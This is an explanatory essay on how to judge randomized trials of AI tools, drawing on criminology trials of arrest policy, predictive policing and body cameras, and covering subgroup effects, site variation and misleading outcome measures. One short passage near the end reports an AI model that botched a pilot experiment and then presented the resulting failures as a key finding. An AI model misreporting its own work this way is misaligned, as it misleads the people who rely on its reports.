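Unpublished failures may be a greater danger with AI than in criminal justice. A government agency that funds a probation trial expects a report, but a company that tests its software on its own customers doesn't have to tell anyone the results. If a vendor pilots a useless tool with 20 customers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one pilot will show a statistically significant benefit, and that pilot could become the published case study. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because they don't know how many pilots took place. A public register that listed each trial before its results were known would give them that number.

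The AI trials described so far give only weak evidence on whether vendors' own results are inflated. Of the two Penda studies, OpenAI helped analyze only the first, which had the more favorable main result. That looks like the pattern in criminology, but the studies measured different main outcomes, and physicians' ratings of the records favored the tool in both.

Other developers have published disappointing results about their own products, as Microsoft researchers did with Copilot and the creators of Tutor CoPilot did with year-end test scores. So developers do not always withhold bad results, though nobody can count how many they have withheld.

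Penda's experience gives more support to the idea that developers get better results through better implementation. In the first study, the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16% after the clinics began coaching staff. The same evaluators measured both periods, so a change of evaluator can't explain the increase, although other things may have changed. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might reasonably plan for a reduction closer to 6%.

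## Who is helped and who is harmed?

A trial's average effect can combine gains for some people with losses for others, so an organization that plans around the average may be surprised. In a hypothetical example, an agency offers an AI adviser to half of 2,000 job seekers, chosen by lottery, and counts how many find work within three months.

| Job seekers | Found work without the adviser | Found work with it | Effect |
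|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with recent work experience | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| 1,000 without it | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| All 2,000 | 50% | 50.5% | +0.5 points |

The adviser helps one group and harms the other, but an agency that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it does almost nothing. Researchers call these heterogeneous effects. The effect within one group, such as the six-point gain, is a subgroup effect. The difference between two subgroup effects, here 11 points, is an interaction, and researchers use an interaction test to check whether chance could easily explain it. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 2.5 to 19.5 points, so the two groups probably respond differently.

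A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ because only one result is statistically significant. Suppose the inexperienced job seekers had gained three points instead of losing five. The six-point gain among experienced job seekers is just statistically significant and the three-point gain would not be, but that wouldn't show that the adviser works only for experienced people. The difference between the gains would be three points, with an interval from about −5.5 to 11.5, which is no evidence that the groups differ.

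### Did arrest make unemployed suspects more violent?

Criminologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether the effect of arrest depends on who is arrested. The Milwaukee arrest trial had found no lasting benefit from arrest overall. In *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers*, Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues (1992) looked for differences between groups of suspects in the trial. They theorized that arrest frightens people who have something to lose, such as a job or a marriage. They used reports that police phoned in to a women's shelter whenever officers came across a domestic assault. Short arrests in the trial lasted about three hours, and full arrests lasted about eleven hours or more.

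| Outcome | Suspects | Warning | Short arrest | Full arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reports per 100 suspects per year | Employed | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| | Unemployed | 52 | 84 | 75 |
| Suspects with a new report within six months | Employed | 28% | 17% | 20% |
| | Unemployed | 26% | 31% | 28% |

Sherman and colleagues concluded that arrest deterred employed suspects and made unemployed ones more violent. They found the same pattern in Omaha, where incidents fell more among employed suspects than in Milwaukee and rose less among unemployed ones. In Omaha, 19% of employed suspects reoffended after arrest and 28% without it, while among unemployed suspects 57% reoffended after arrest and 53% without it. Marriage had the opposite effect from employment there, though it should have had the same one. *Deterrent Effect of Arrest* (Berk, Campbell and colleagues, 1992) combined four of the replications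 and also found that arrest worked better for some suspects than for others. *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* (Sherman and Harris, 2014) later summarized that analysis as finding arrest ineffective among the unemployed, which is a weaker claim than that it made them more violent.

Sherman had named unemployment as a likely influence on how suspects respond to arrest four years before the Milwaukee experiment began. However, he had predicted only that arrest would deter unemployed suspects less, not that it would make them more likely to reoffend.

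The evidence for backfiring comes mostly from the number of incidents. Sherman's team tested those counts for an interaction with employment and got a p-value of 0.006, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups really respond alike. But the team used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. Repeat violence usually varies more than that, because most suspects have no new incidents and a few have many, so the model makes chance differences look more convincing than they are. Maxwell and colleagues, who later pooled the five replications, rejected Poisson models for all their own counts for this reason. If the variance in Milwaukee was twice the average, the employment result would just miss significance.

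The employment records may also be flawed. A lottery makes arrested and warned suspects comparable within each employment group only if researchers learn who has a job in the same way for everyone. Sherman and Harris report that 48% of the arrested suspects in Milwaukee had jobs, compared with 35% of those the police warned. Chance would produce such a gap about once in 50,000 lotteries. Similarly, 42% of arrested suspects were recorded as high school graduates, compared with 26% of warned ones.

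One possible explanation is that police collected fuller details from suspects they booked. If so, some warned suspects who had jobs may have been counted as unemployed. They would have made the warned suspects in that group look better behaved, so arrest would have seemed to backfire among the unemployed even if it didn't.

### What the pooled analysis tested

Sherman and Harris write that a pooled analysis of all six trials "confirmed the different effects on jobless versus employed suspects." They cite the 2002 paper by Maxwell and colleagues, which doesn't support that claim. That paper pooled five trials, leaving out Minneapolis, and reports no test of whether the effect of arrest depended on employment.

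A model that could test this would look like:

*log-odds of reoffending = a + b × arrest + c × employed + d × (arrest × employed)*

Here *arrest* and *employed* are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. *c* is how much less often employed suspects reoffend when police don't arrest them. *d* is the interaction, or how much the effect of arrest differs between employed and unemployed suspects. Maxwell's team included employment only as a covariate, a characteristic whose influence the model adjusts for, so their published models have *b* and *c* but not *d*. They found that employed suspects reoffended less on four of five measures, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them. Employed suspects are therefore a lower risk in general, but we can't tell from this whether arrest affects them differently.

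The interaction they did test, between arrest and site, was not significant. Berk and colleagues point out that if arrest works better on some suspects, its average effect in a city should depend on the mix of suspects there. Some 55% of Milwaukee's suspects were unemployed, compared with 28% in the pooled sample, so if arrest works less well on unemployed suspects, it should have done worse in Milwaukee. The lack of a detectable difference between sites counts slightly against a large gap in arrest's effect between employed and unemployed suspects, but the test was too weak to settle the matter. The pooled data include employment status for all 4,032 suspects, so researchers could estimate *d* directly.

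Even if the difference between employed and unemployed suspects were confirmed, it would be hard to act on, because police would have to arrest people with jobs and only warn people without them for the same assault. Berk's team doubted that the finding would be useful unless officers could identify good risks at the scene and the law let officers treat suspects differently. They preferred measures after arrest, such as setting very high bail for dangerous suspects and helping victims find shelter.

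### Why interactions need such large trials

Suppose a trial has *N* people, half in each arm, and two subgroups of equal size. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error of the average effect, which measures its typical chance variation, is:

*2σ / √N*

Each subgroup has only half the people, so the standard error of its effect is *2σ / √(N/2)*. Subtracting one subgroup effect from the other combines the uncertainty of both, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again:

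*√2 × 2σ / √(N/2) = 4σ / √N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times the sample.

For example, suppose a trial of 1,000 students has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of four points on a test. If half the students gain six points and the other half gain two, the interaction is also four points, but detecting it with the same power takes 4,000 students. If the gains are five and three points, it takes 16,000. The original trial would detect these interactions only about 29% and 11% of the time. As with average effects, estimates of the interactions that reach significance in such a small trial will usually be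 exaggerated.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite danger, a false discovery. If an intervention does nothing for anyone, the chance of at least one significant result across *k* independent tests at the usual 5% threshold is:

*1 − 0.95^k*

If a treatment has no effect in any subgroup, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for 20. Sherman and Harris ran 22 subgroup tests in their study of deaths among the Milwaukee victims, who were more likely to have died within 23 years if police had arrested their partners. Four tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the groups overlapped, so the four results are not independent evidence. The tests also measured the effect of arrest within each group, not the difference between groups. Arrest was associated with 98% more deaths among Black victims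 and 9% more among white victims, but a rough test of the difference between these effects, based on the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.24.

In the most striking result, 14 of the 125 employed Black victims whose partners were arrested died, compared with none of the 67 whose partners were warned (p = 0.003). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, here 22, which lowers it to 0.0023. The result narrowly misses that threshold. The correction is strict when tests overlap, so the finding deserves a second trial, but it isn't a sound basis for policy yet.

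Researchers can reduce the problem by naming a few subgroups in advance, as they do with the primary outcome. They can also hold a separate lottery within each subgroup, which keeps the treatment and control groups balanced. Sherman's team considered this in Milwaukee, but feared that separate lotteries by personal characteristics would cause enough controversy to end the project.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

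A trial of AI business advice in Kenya took both precautions. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 people who ran small businesses such as food stalls and poultry farms. In 2023 they randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4 mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, so that both groups had some help and similar reasons to report good news. The researchers stratified the lottery, drawing separately among businesses that had been doing better or worse, and among men and women.

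The outcome combined revenue and profit from four surveys over two months. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Businesses | Effect of the AI mentor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

Weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, and stronger ones did about 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, whose interval includes zero. The interval for the difference between the two groups is about twice as wide as the one for the average effect, as the formula predicts.

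Otis and colleagues had registered three subgroup comparisons in advance: past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only the comparison by past performance showed a detectable difference, and its p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.03 after they corrected for testing all three. This is stronger evidence than the employment split in Milwaukee, though it still comes from one trial.

The reason the weaker businesses lost is less clear. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues suggested that the owners of these businesses asked about harder problems, such as how to rescue a shop that was losing customers. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the gap to which advice owners chose to follow. For example, an owner may lose money by following a generic suggestion to cut prices, or gain by choosing a new product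 that suits the business. The lottery can't show which explanation is right because it determined only who got the mentor, not what they asked or which advice they followed.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI at work, examined 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gain for novices at 34%.

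The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than in a randomized trial, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. That comparison isolates the assistant's effect only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Novices improve quickly without any help, so if managers gave the assistant first to teams whose new staff were learning fastest, some ordinary learning would look like an effect of AI.

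By mid-2025, AI generally seemed to help weaker workers more than stronger ones. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a review, calls this a "consistent pattern" and cites an experiment with 758 consultants, in which below-average consultants improved by 43% with GPT-4 and stronger ones by 17%. If those figures compare people with their own earlier scores, they exaggerate the difference, because some people score badly on a first task through bad luck and would do better on the next one even without AI (regression to the mean). Comparing low scorers who have AI with low scorers who don't removes this problem.

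More recent experiments don't fit the rule neatly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 6% in the lowest-performing fifth, 11% in the middle fifth and 4% in the top fifth. Whole conversations became detectably shorter only in the lowest and middle fifths. This pattern may be partly chance, since the second-lowest fifth showed no clear change.

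Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants concept maps to structure their work narrowed the spread in results. Inexperience at a job is therefore different from inexperience at using AI, and a trial that measures only job experience may miss the skill that predicts who benefits.

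*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes an explanation for the conflicting results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies reliable expertise that weaker users lack, as when the support assistant passed on the habits of successful agents. It widens gaps or does harm when users must judge for themselves what to accept, as the Kenyan owners did. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but it was proposed after the results were known. Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for math tutors to use, fits less well. Tutors decided whether to use each suggestion, yet students of the lowest-rated tutors gained most. The reliability of the advice may matter more than who decides whether to use it.

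The evidence does not support a general rule that AI helps novices most. An organization deploying a system has to find out who gains in its own setting, but most studies are too small to tell. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift studies, experiments that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. The researchers suggested measuring participants' experience with AI beforehand and stratifying the random assignment by it. But the median study they discussed had 110 participants. A simple trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between novices and experts only if the difference is at least about 1.07 standard deviations, four times the gap between weaker and stronger businesses in Kenya.

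## Why does a tool that worked in one place fail in another?

An AI system's effect can differ between places as well as between people. Researchers call this site dependence. Criminologists have looked for it in software that predicts where crime will happen and in cameras that police officers wear. Trials of each reported very different results in different cities. Some of those differences may come from how officers used the technology, but others come from chance or from trials that compared different things.

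### Predicting crime in Shreveport

In predictive policing, a statistical model forecasts where crime is likely and police patrol those places. The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomized trial of this approach in 2012. Its analysts built their own model, a logistic regression based on past property crimes, calls about disorder and juvenile arrests. For each 400-by-400-foot square on a grid, the model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month. Maps showed squares with a 40–60% chance in orange and those with a higher chance in red.

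Three districts received the maps by lottery, and three others served as a control group. Both groups could pay officers overtime for extra patrols against property crime. The control districts sent those patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered, so the trial tested whether predictions work better than an ordinary crime map.

Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND, a research organization, evaluated the trial and found no significant difference in property crime between districts that used the predictions and districts that didn't. Compared with the same seven months a year earlier, property crime fell by about 40 incidents per district with the predictions and by 24 without them. The gap of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more, compared with an earlier average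 of about 340. Because the trial had only six districts, the predictions would have had to cut crime by about 30% for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The department had planned monthly meetings to decide what officers should do in the marked squares, but commanders never held them. One command, which covered two of the three districts, put two officers in each car and freed them from routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations and asked about recent property crimes. The other command put one officer in each car, still assigned routine calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. The first command spent about 2,000 officer hours per district and the second about 1,200.

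In the first four months, property crime was 35% lower in the first command's districts than in their control districts, while the second command had no clear change. RAND's team warns against crediting the first command's methods, because crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much at several points before the trial. The team also identified September as a main source of the apparent benefit, and by then total patrol hours had already fallen by nearly two-thirds.

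Officers may not have learned much from the maps. The marked squares changed little from month to month, and researchers riding along on patrol heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were.

### An earthquake model in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 meters and estimates the crime rate in each one:

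*rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))*

Here *μ* is the box's long-run crime rate, estimated from the past year. The sum adds risk for each earlier crime in the box, where *tᵢ* is the time of that crime. Each crime sets off *θ* more on average, and *ω* determines how quickly the added risk fades. The software picked the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

In Kent, England, the researchers tested only the model's accuracy and sent no patrols. In the Maidstone area, the model's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% for boxes chosen by a police crime analyst. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

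In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a random draw each day determined whether officers received maps with boxes chosen by the model or by an analyst. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the boxes and use their own judgment there. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

The paper reports that patrols using the model's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues based this figure on a comparison of days when officers spent more or less time in the model's boxes, not on the lottery. They estimated how much lower crime was with the usual amount of patrol than with none. But officers have less spare time on days with a lot of crime, so days with more patrol would tend to have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

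The paper's counts also allow a comparison of the days as the lottery assigned them.

| Division | Crimes per day with the model's boxes | Crimes per day with the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the model's days. Chance alone could shift that figure by about six points in either direction, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

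A large difference between the model and the analyst was never likely. On days when officers did not have the model's boxes for Southwest, those boxes contained 4.7% of the division's crimes, while the analyst's boxes, tested in the same way, contained 2.1%. Even if patrols had prevented every crime inside the boxes, the model would have beaten the analyst by less than 3% of all crime, unless patrols also deterred crime elsewhere. Mohler's team thinks patrols did deter crime elsewhere, because an offender who sees one may lie low for hours. But patrols in Southwest would have had to prevent more crime than the boxes contained to achieve a 7.4% reduction.

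Two of the paper's authors co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing to police departments, and they and three others held stock in it. The trial therefore calls for the same caution as other trials by developers.

### Different patrols in Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) focused on what officers should do with predictions. The city's police used HunchLab, a commercial program that learned from past crimes and features of each area, such as schools, bus stops and housing. For each eight-hour shift, it marked three squares in each district, each 500 feet on a side.

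The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions. In five districts, officers had no access to the program. In another five, supervisors pointed out the squares at the start of the shift. Five more also sent a marked car to patrol the squares, and the last five sent an unmarked car instead. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

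With marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower than in the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher, so the paper's claim of "substantial benefits" is too strong. Property crime did not fall with unmarked cars or with briefings alone. Violent crime was higher with marked cars and with briefings, though chance could explain those increases too.

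The crime counts were small because little crime happens in a few city blocks during one shift. The five control districts together recorded 68 property crimes in the target areas over the three months, so a 31% reduction would have prevented about 21. Officers also could not always stay in the target areas. Observers rode along on 79 shifts in the property crime phase, and at least half of the cars spent only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift there.

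| | Shreveport | Los Angeles | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lottery assigned | 6 districts | 510 days in 3 divisions | 20 districts |
| Comparison | Extra patrols guided by an ordinary crime map | Patrols guided by an analyst | Normal policing |
| Effect on crime | No detectable difference | About 1% lower, within chance | 31% lower with marked cars, within chance |
| Who ran it | Police, with RAND as evaluator | Researchers, five with stock in PredPol, and police | Researchers with no financial stake, and police |

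The randomized comparisons do not show that predictive policing works in some cities and not in others, even though the published headline results were no effect, 7.4% and 31%. All three comparisons are compatible with both no effect and a modest benefit, and each compares predictions with something different.

The amount of patrol may matter more than the quality of the prediction. Mohler's team describes an earlier experiment in Philadelphia in which police chose hot spots simply by ranking places on three years of crime records. New officers patrolled these areas on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and the areas had 23% fewer crimes than the control areas.

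### Cameras that officers can switch off

Body-worn cameras provide better evidence that effects vary between places. Supporters hope that officers and the people they deal with will behave better if they know a camera is recording.

The first randomized trial of police body cameras took place in Rialto, a small city in California. Over 12 months, researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 shifts, half to officers who were supposed to record every encounter with the public and half to officers who carried no camera. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports that officers used force about half as often on camera shifts. Complaints against officers fell by about 90%, but that figure compares the trial with the year before it, so random assignment doesn't rule out other causes.

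Ariel's team then analyzed ten trials in eight police departments, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On average, cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force, but results differed between sites. A statistic called Q measures the spread of the results. If cameras had the same true effect at all ten sites, Q would average 9. It was 17.9. The share of the variation beyond what chance would produce is called *I²*:

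*I² = (Q − 9) / Q = (17.9 − 9) / 17.9 ≈ 50%*

The researchers thought officers' discretion might explain this. The trial rules required officers on camera shifts to start recording as soon as they left the car and to warn people that they were on camera. Some departments enforced the rules, but others let officers decide when to record.

| How officers used the cameras | Sites | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
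|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Used discretion on camera shifts only | 3 | 71% higher |
| Used discretion on all shifts | 4 | No detectable difference |

Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers who could choose when to record switched on the camera when an encounter was already turning violent, and that this may have provoked people further. Their published figures imply that grouping the trials by compliance accounts for about 15 of the 17.9 points of Q, a measure of how much results vary between trials. Differences in compliance could therefore explain nearly all the variation beyond chance.

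But the lottery assigned only shifts, not whether officers followed the camera rules. A department that can enforce those rules may also supervise officers more closely in other ways, which could change how they respond to being filmed. Two of the three sites that followed the rules were also very small, with fewer than 25 officers and 134 shifts each.

The team's measure, force per arrest, adds some doubt. In a separate trial in Mesa, Arizona, officers with cameras were less likely to make arrests. If cameras reduce arrests, force per arrest can rise even when officers use force no more often.

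A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., gives reason to doubt that compliance is enough. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly gave cameras to about half of 2,224 officers. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most seem to have followed the rules. Yet they used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, a difference smaller than its standard error of 87. The researchers randomized separately in each of the seven police districts and detected no effect in any of them.

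Two features of Washington could have hidden a benefit of the cameras. About a third of calls involved both officers with cameras and officers without them, and residents often film the police themselves. Yokum and colleagues checked for both problems. They found that use of force did not change in either group after the cameras arrived, and that the cameras made no difference at night, when fewer residents are filming. Neither check is conclusive, but together they make a large hidden effect unlikely.

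In the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, by contrast, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues found in a field experiment that cameras calmed conflicts. The effect was stronger in incidents that had seemed minor at first, and it depended on the officer's rank. The researchers think junior officers had more to lose if a camera caught them behaving badly. If so, the same cameras could have different effects in two departments that promote officers differently, even if officers in both followed all the rules.

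### How far can a new site be from the average?

Statisticians describe variation between sites with a random-effects model:

*measured effect at site i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ*

Here *μ* is the average true effect across all sites, and *uᵢ* is the gap between that average and the true effect at site *i*. The standard deviation of these gaps is *τ* (tau). The chance error in that site's trial is *eᵢ*. A larger trial at the same site makes *eᵢ* smaller but doesn't change *uᵢ*.

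In an invented example, hospitals install an alert system to prevent complications. The risk ratio is the risk of complications with the system divided by the risk without it. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, on which a halving and a doubling of risk are equally far from zero. Suppose the average log risk ratio is −0.10, which means a risk ratio of 0.90 and a cut of about 10%. Suppose also that *τ* is 0.15 and that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Then 95% of hospitals have a true effect in this range:

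*−0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = −0.39 to 0.19*

These correspond to risk ratios of 0.67 and 1.21, so the same system could cut complications by a third in one hospital and raise them by a fifth in another. In a quarter of hospitals, the log risk ratio is above zero, which means the system does harm.

A confidence interval for the average would give no hint of this. Suppose 20 hospitals run trials, each with a standard error of 0.10. The standard error of the average is:

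*√((0.15² + 0.10²) / 20) = 0.040*

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect then runs from a 16% cut in complications to a 2% cut. Researchers could correctly report a statistically significant average reduction, but a hospital manager could easily misread this to mean that the system will reduce complications at every hospital.

The manager needs a prediction interval, which gives the plausible range for the true effect at a new site. It combines the variation between sites with the uncertainty about the average:

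*average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)*

| | Trials in 20 hospitals | Trials in 500 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the average | 16% cut to 2% cut | 11% cut to 8% cut |
| Prediction interval for a new hospital | 33% cut to 23% rise | 33% cut to 21% rise |

Adding 480 hospitals makes the average far more precise but barely helps the manager of the next one.

The example also assumes that researchers know *τ*. They cannot estimate it from a trial at one site, however large, and can estimate it only roughly from trials at a few sites. If they measured the effect at each of five sites perfectly and estimated *τ* at 0.15, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.09 to 0.43. With 20 sites and the same estimate, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.22. In practice each site's effect is also uncertain, so the intervals would be wider.

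The published figures for the ten camera trials imply a *τ* of at least about 0.18, with effects measured in standard deviations. The confidence interval for the average effect ran from −0.09 to 0.13, but the effect in a new department could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.37. The 37% fall at the sites that followed the rules was −0.35 on this scale and the 71% rise was 0.39, so both are close to the edges of the range for a new department.

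If compliance explains the variation, a department can narrow this range by enforcing the recording rule. Researchers can test such explanations by adding site characteristics to the model, but each site then counts as only one observation. Ten sites might differ in size, leadership, training and crime rate, and no analysis could reliably separate the effects of all four.

### Early adopters can differ from everyone else

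A prediction interval is useful only if the new site resembles the ones in the trials. Places that volunteer to test something often have a reason to expect it to work there. If the effects in those places are larger than elsewhere, the trials have site selection bias.

The economist Hunt Allcott studied an energy-saving program in the United States that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. He had data from 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions based on the first ten trials were much too optimistic for the next 101, even though they used detailed information about the households. Utilities in areas with more environmentally minded customers had tended to adopt the program first, and those customers responded more strongly. Utilities had also started with households that used a lot of energy and could save more.

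The invented hospital example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the half of hospitals where the alert system works best adopt it first. On average, the system would cut complications by 20% at those hospitals and raise them by 2% at the others. More trials among the early adopters would estimate the 20% more precisely, but that figure would still be wrong for the other hospitals.

Real selection is rarely that complete, but AI vendors have good reasons to choose favorable sites for their first trials. A hospital with tidy electronic records, spare technical staff and an enthusiastic head of department is easier to work with. These features may also help the system work better there.

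### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save patients. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and many hospitals adopted it. Researchers then tested the model on patients from somewhere other than the place that supplied its training data, a check called external validation. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Liu and colleagues in their review of automated decision systems.

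By those figures, most alerts were false alarms. If seven in every 100 patients had sepsis, the model would flag about 18 patients, and only two or three of them would have it. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the correct alerts.

Liu's team explains that developers usually build such models for a different population, task or setting from the one where they are used, so buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures. For example, a sepsis model might depend on a blood test. An abnormal result can be an early warning at a hospital where doctors order that test for every feverish patient. But if doctors order it only when they already suspect sepsis, they learn nothing new from the alert.

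Other sepsis systems have done better. The same review describes some that led to more treatment and performed well in a second location. A before-and-after comparison of another system found fewer deaths, though that kind of comparison is weaker evidence.

External validation checks only whether a model's accuracy carries over to a new place. An accurate model may still not bring the same benefit there, for example if the hospital has too few nurses at night to act on the alerts.

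Measuring how much benefit varies between sites takes randomized trials at many of them, and the AI trials described so far give only partial information. In the second Penda trial in Kenya, the estimated effect of AI Consult varied little between 16 clinics. But a single company ran them all, with the same software and management, so the effect at a clinic elsewhere could easily fall outside their range. The three experiments with coding assistants covered three companies, too few to estimate *τ* with any confidence. Microsoft's trial of Copilot covered 66 companies, enough to estimate how much the effect on time spent on email varies between them, but that estimate would describe only companies willing to assign the software to their workers by lottery.

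## How can the outcome measure mislead?

A trial can cover dozens of sites and still give the wrong result because of how it measures success. The measure may not track the goal, or the intervention may change how events are recorded. People whose jobs depend on the numbers may alter them, and researchers may pick an outcome after seeing which one came out well. Random assignment prevents none of this, because it makes the groups similar at the start but doesn't ensure that they are measured the same way afterwards. Criminologists know these problems best from recorded crime, the count of offenses in police files.

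### A proxy that doesn't track the goal

Recorded crime is a rough proxy for public safety. For decades the FBI published an Index that added up offenses ranging from theft to murder. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006) reports that criminologists criticized it for giving every offense the same weight. If a city had 20 more murders and 100 fewer thefts, its total would have fallen by 80, making it seem safer. The FBI eventually stopped publishing the total. Medical spending is a similarly poor proxy for how much care people need. Mukundan and colleagues point out that access to care is unequal, so a very ill patient who can't get to a doctor may cost little.

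A proxy can safely replace the goal if the intervention's whole effect on the goal runs through it. In a simple form:

*effect on goal = b × effect on proxy + effect by other routes*

Here *b* is how much the goal changes when something raises the proxy by one unit. If the last term is zero and researchers know *b*, they can calculate the effect on the goal from the proxy alone. If the last term isn't zero, the proxy can improve while the goal gets worse.

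A treatment may change a proxy without changing the goal, even when the two are correlated, so the correlation people often cite to defend a proxy is not enough. In an invented trial, three students practice math alone and three similar students practice with a chatbot.

| Student | Practice score alone | Exam score | Practice score with chatbot | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
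| Average | 60 | 50 | 80 | 45 |
| Strong | 80 | 60 | 100 | 55 |

Within each group, practice scores predict exam scores perfectly, and across all six students the correlation is still 0.66. Yet the chatbot raises practice scores by 20 points and lowers exam scores by 5. If each practice point is normally worth half an exam point, exam scores should have risen by 10. They are 15 points below that prediction because the chatbot did work that would have taught the students something. The Turkish math trial found this kind of reversal, and the second Penda trial found better notes but no detectable benefit to patients.

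To check a proxy, researchers need trials that measured both the proxy and the goal, and what they find may hold only for similar interventions. For example, practice scores could be a good guide to whether a new textbook works but not to whether a chatbot does.

The volume of AI output is easy to measure because software counts it automatically, but it can overstate productivity. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's tasks and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including newer versions of the leading ones, and none met the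 employee standard. A company that counted finished reports would record a large gain, even though someone still had to find and fix the mistakes.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then misread the measure and presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

### An intervention that changes the measure

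Suppose a city sends officers to visit crime victims and offer help. Crime falls, but people come to trust the police more and report a larger share of offenses.

| | Without the visits | With the visits |
|---|---|---|
| True offenses | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share reported | 40% | 46% |
| Recorded offenses | 400 | 414 |

If offenses fall from 1,000 to 900 while the share reported to police rises from 40% to 46%, crime falls by 10% but recorded crime rises by 3.5%, from 400 to 414. Any reporting rate above 44.4% would hide the whole improvement, and a larger trial would only estimate the misleading 3.5% more precisely. Researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the police records, since 414 recorded offenses could mean 900 offenses with 46% reported or 1,035 with 40% reported. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in epidemics, where case counts depend on both the number of infections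 and the share that doctors detect.

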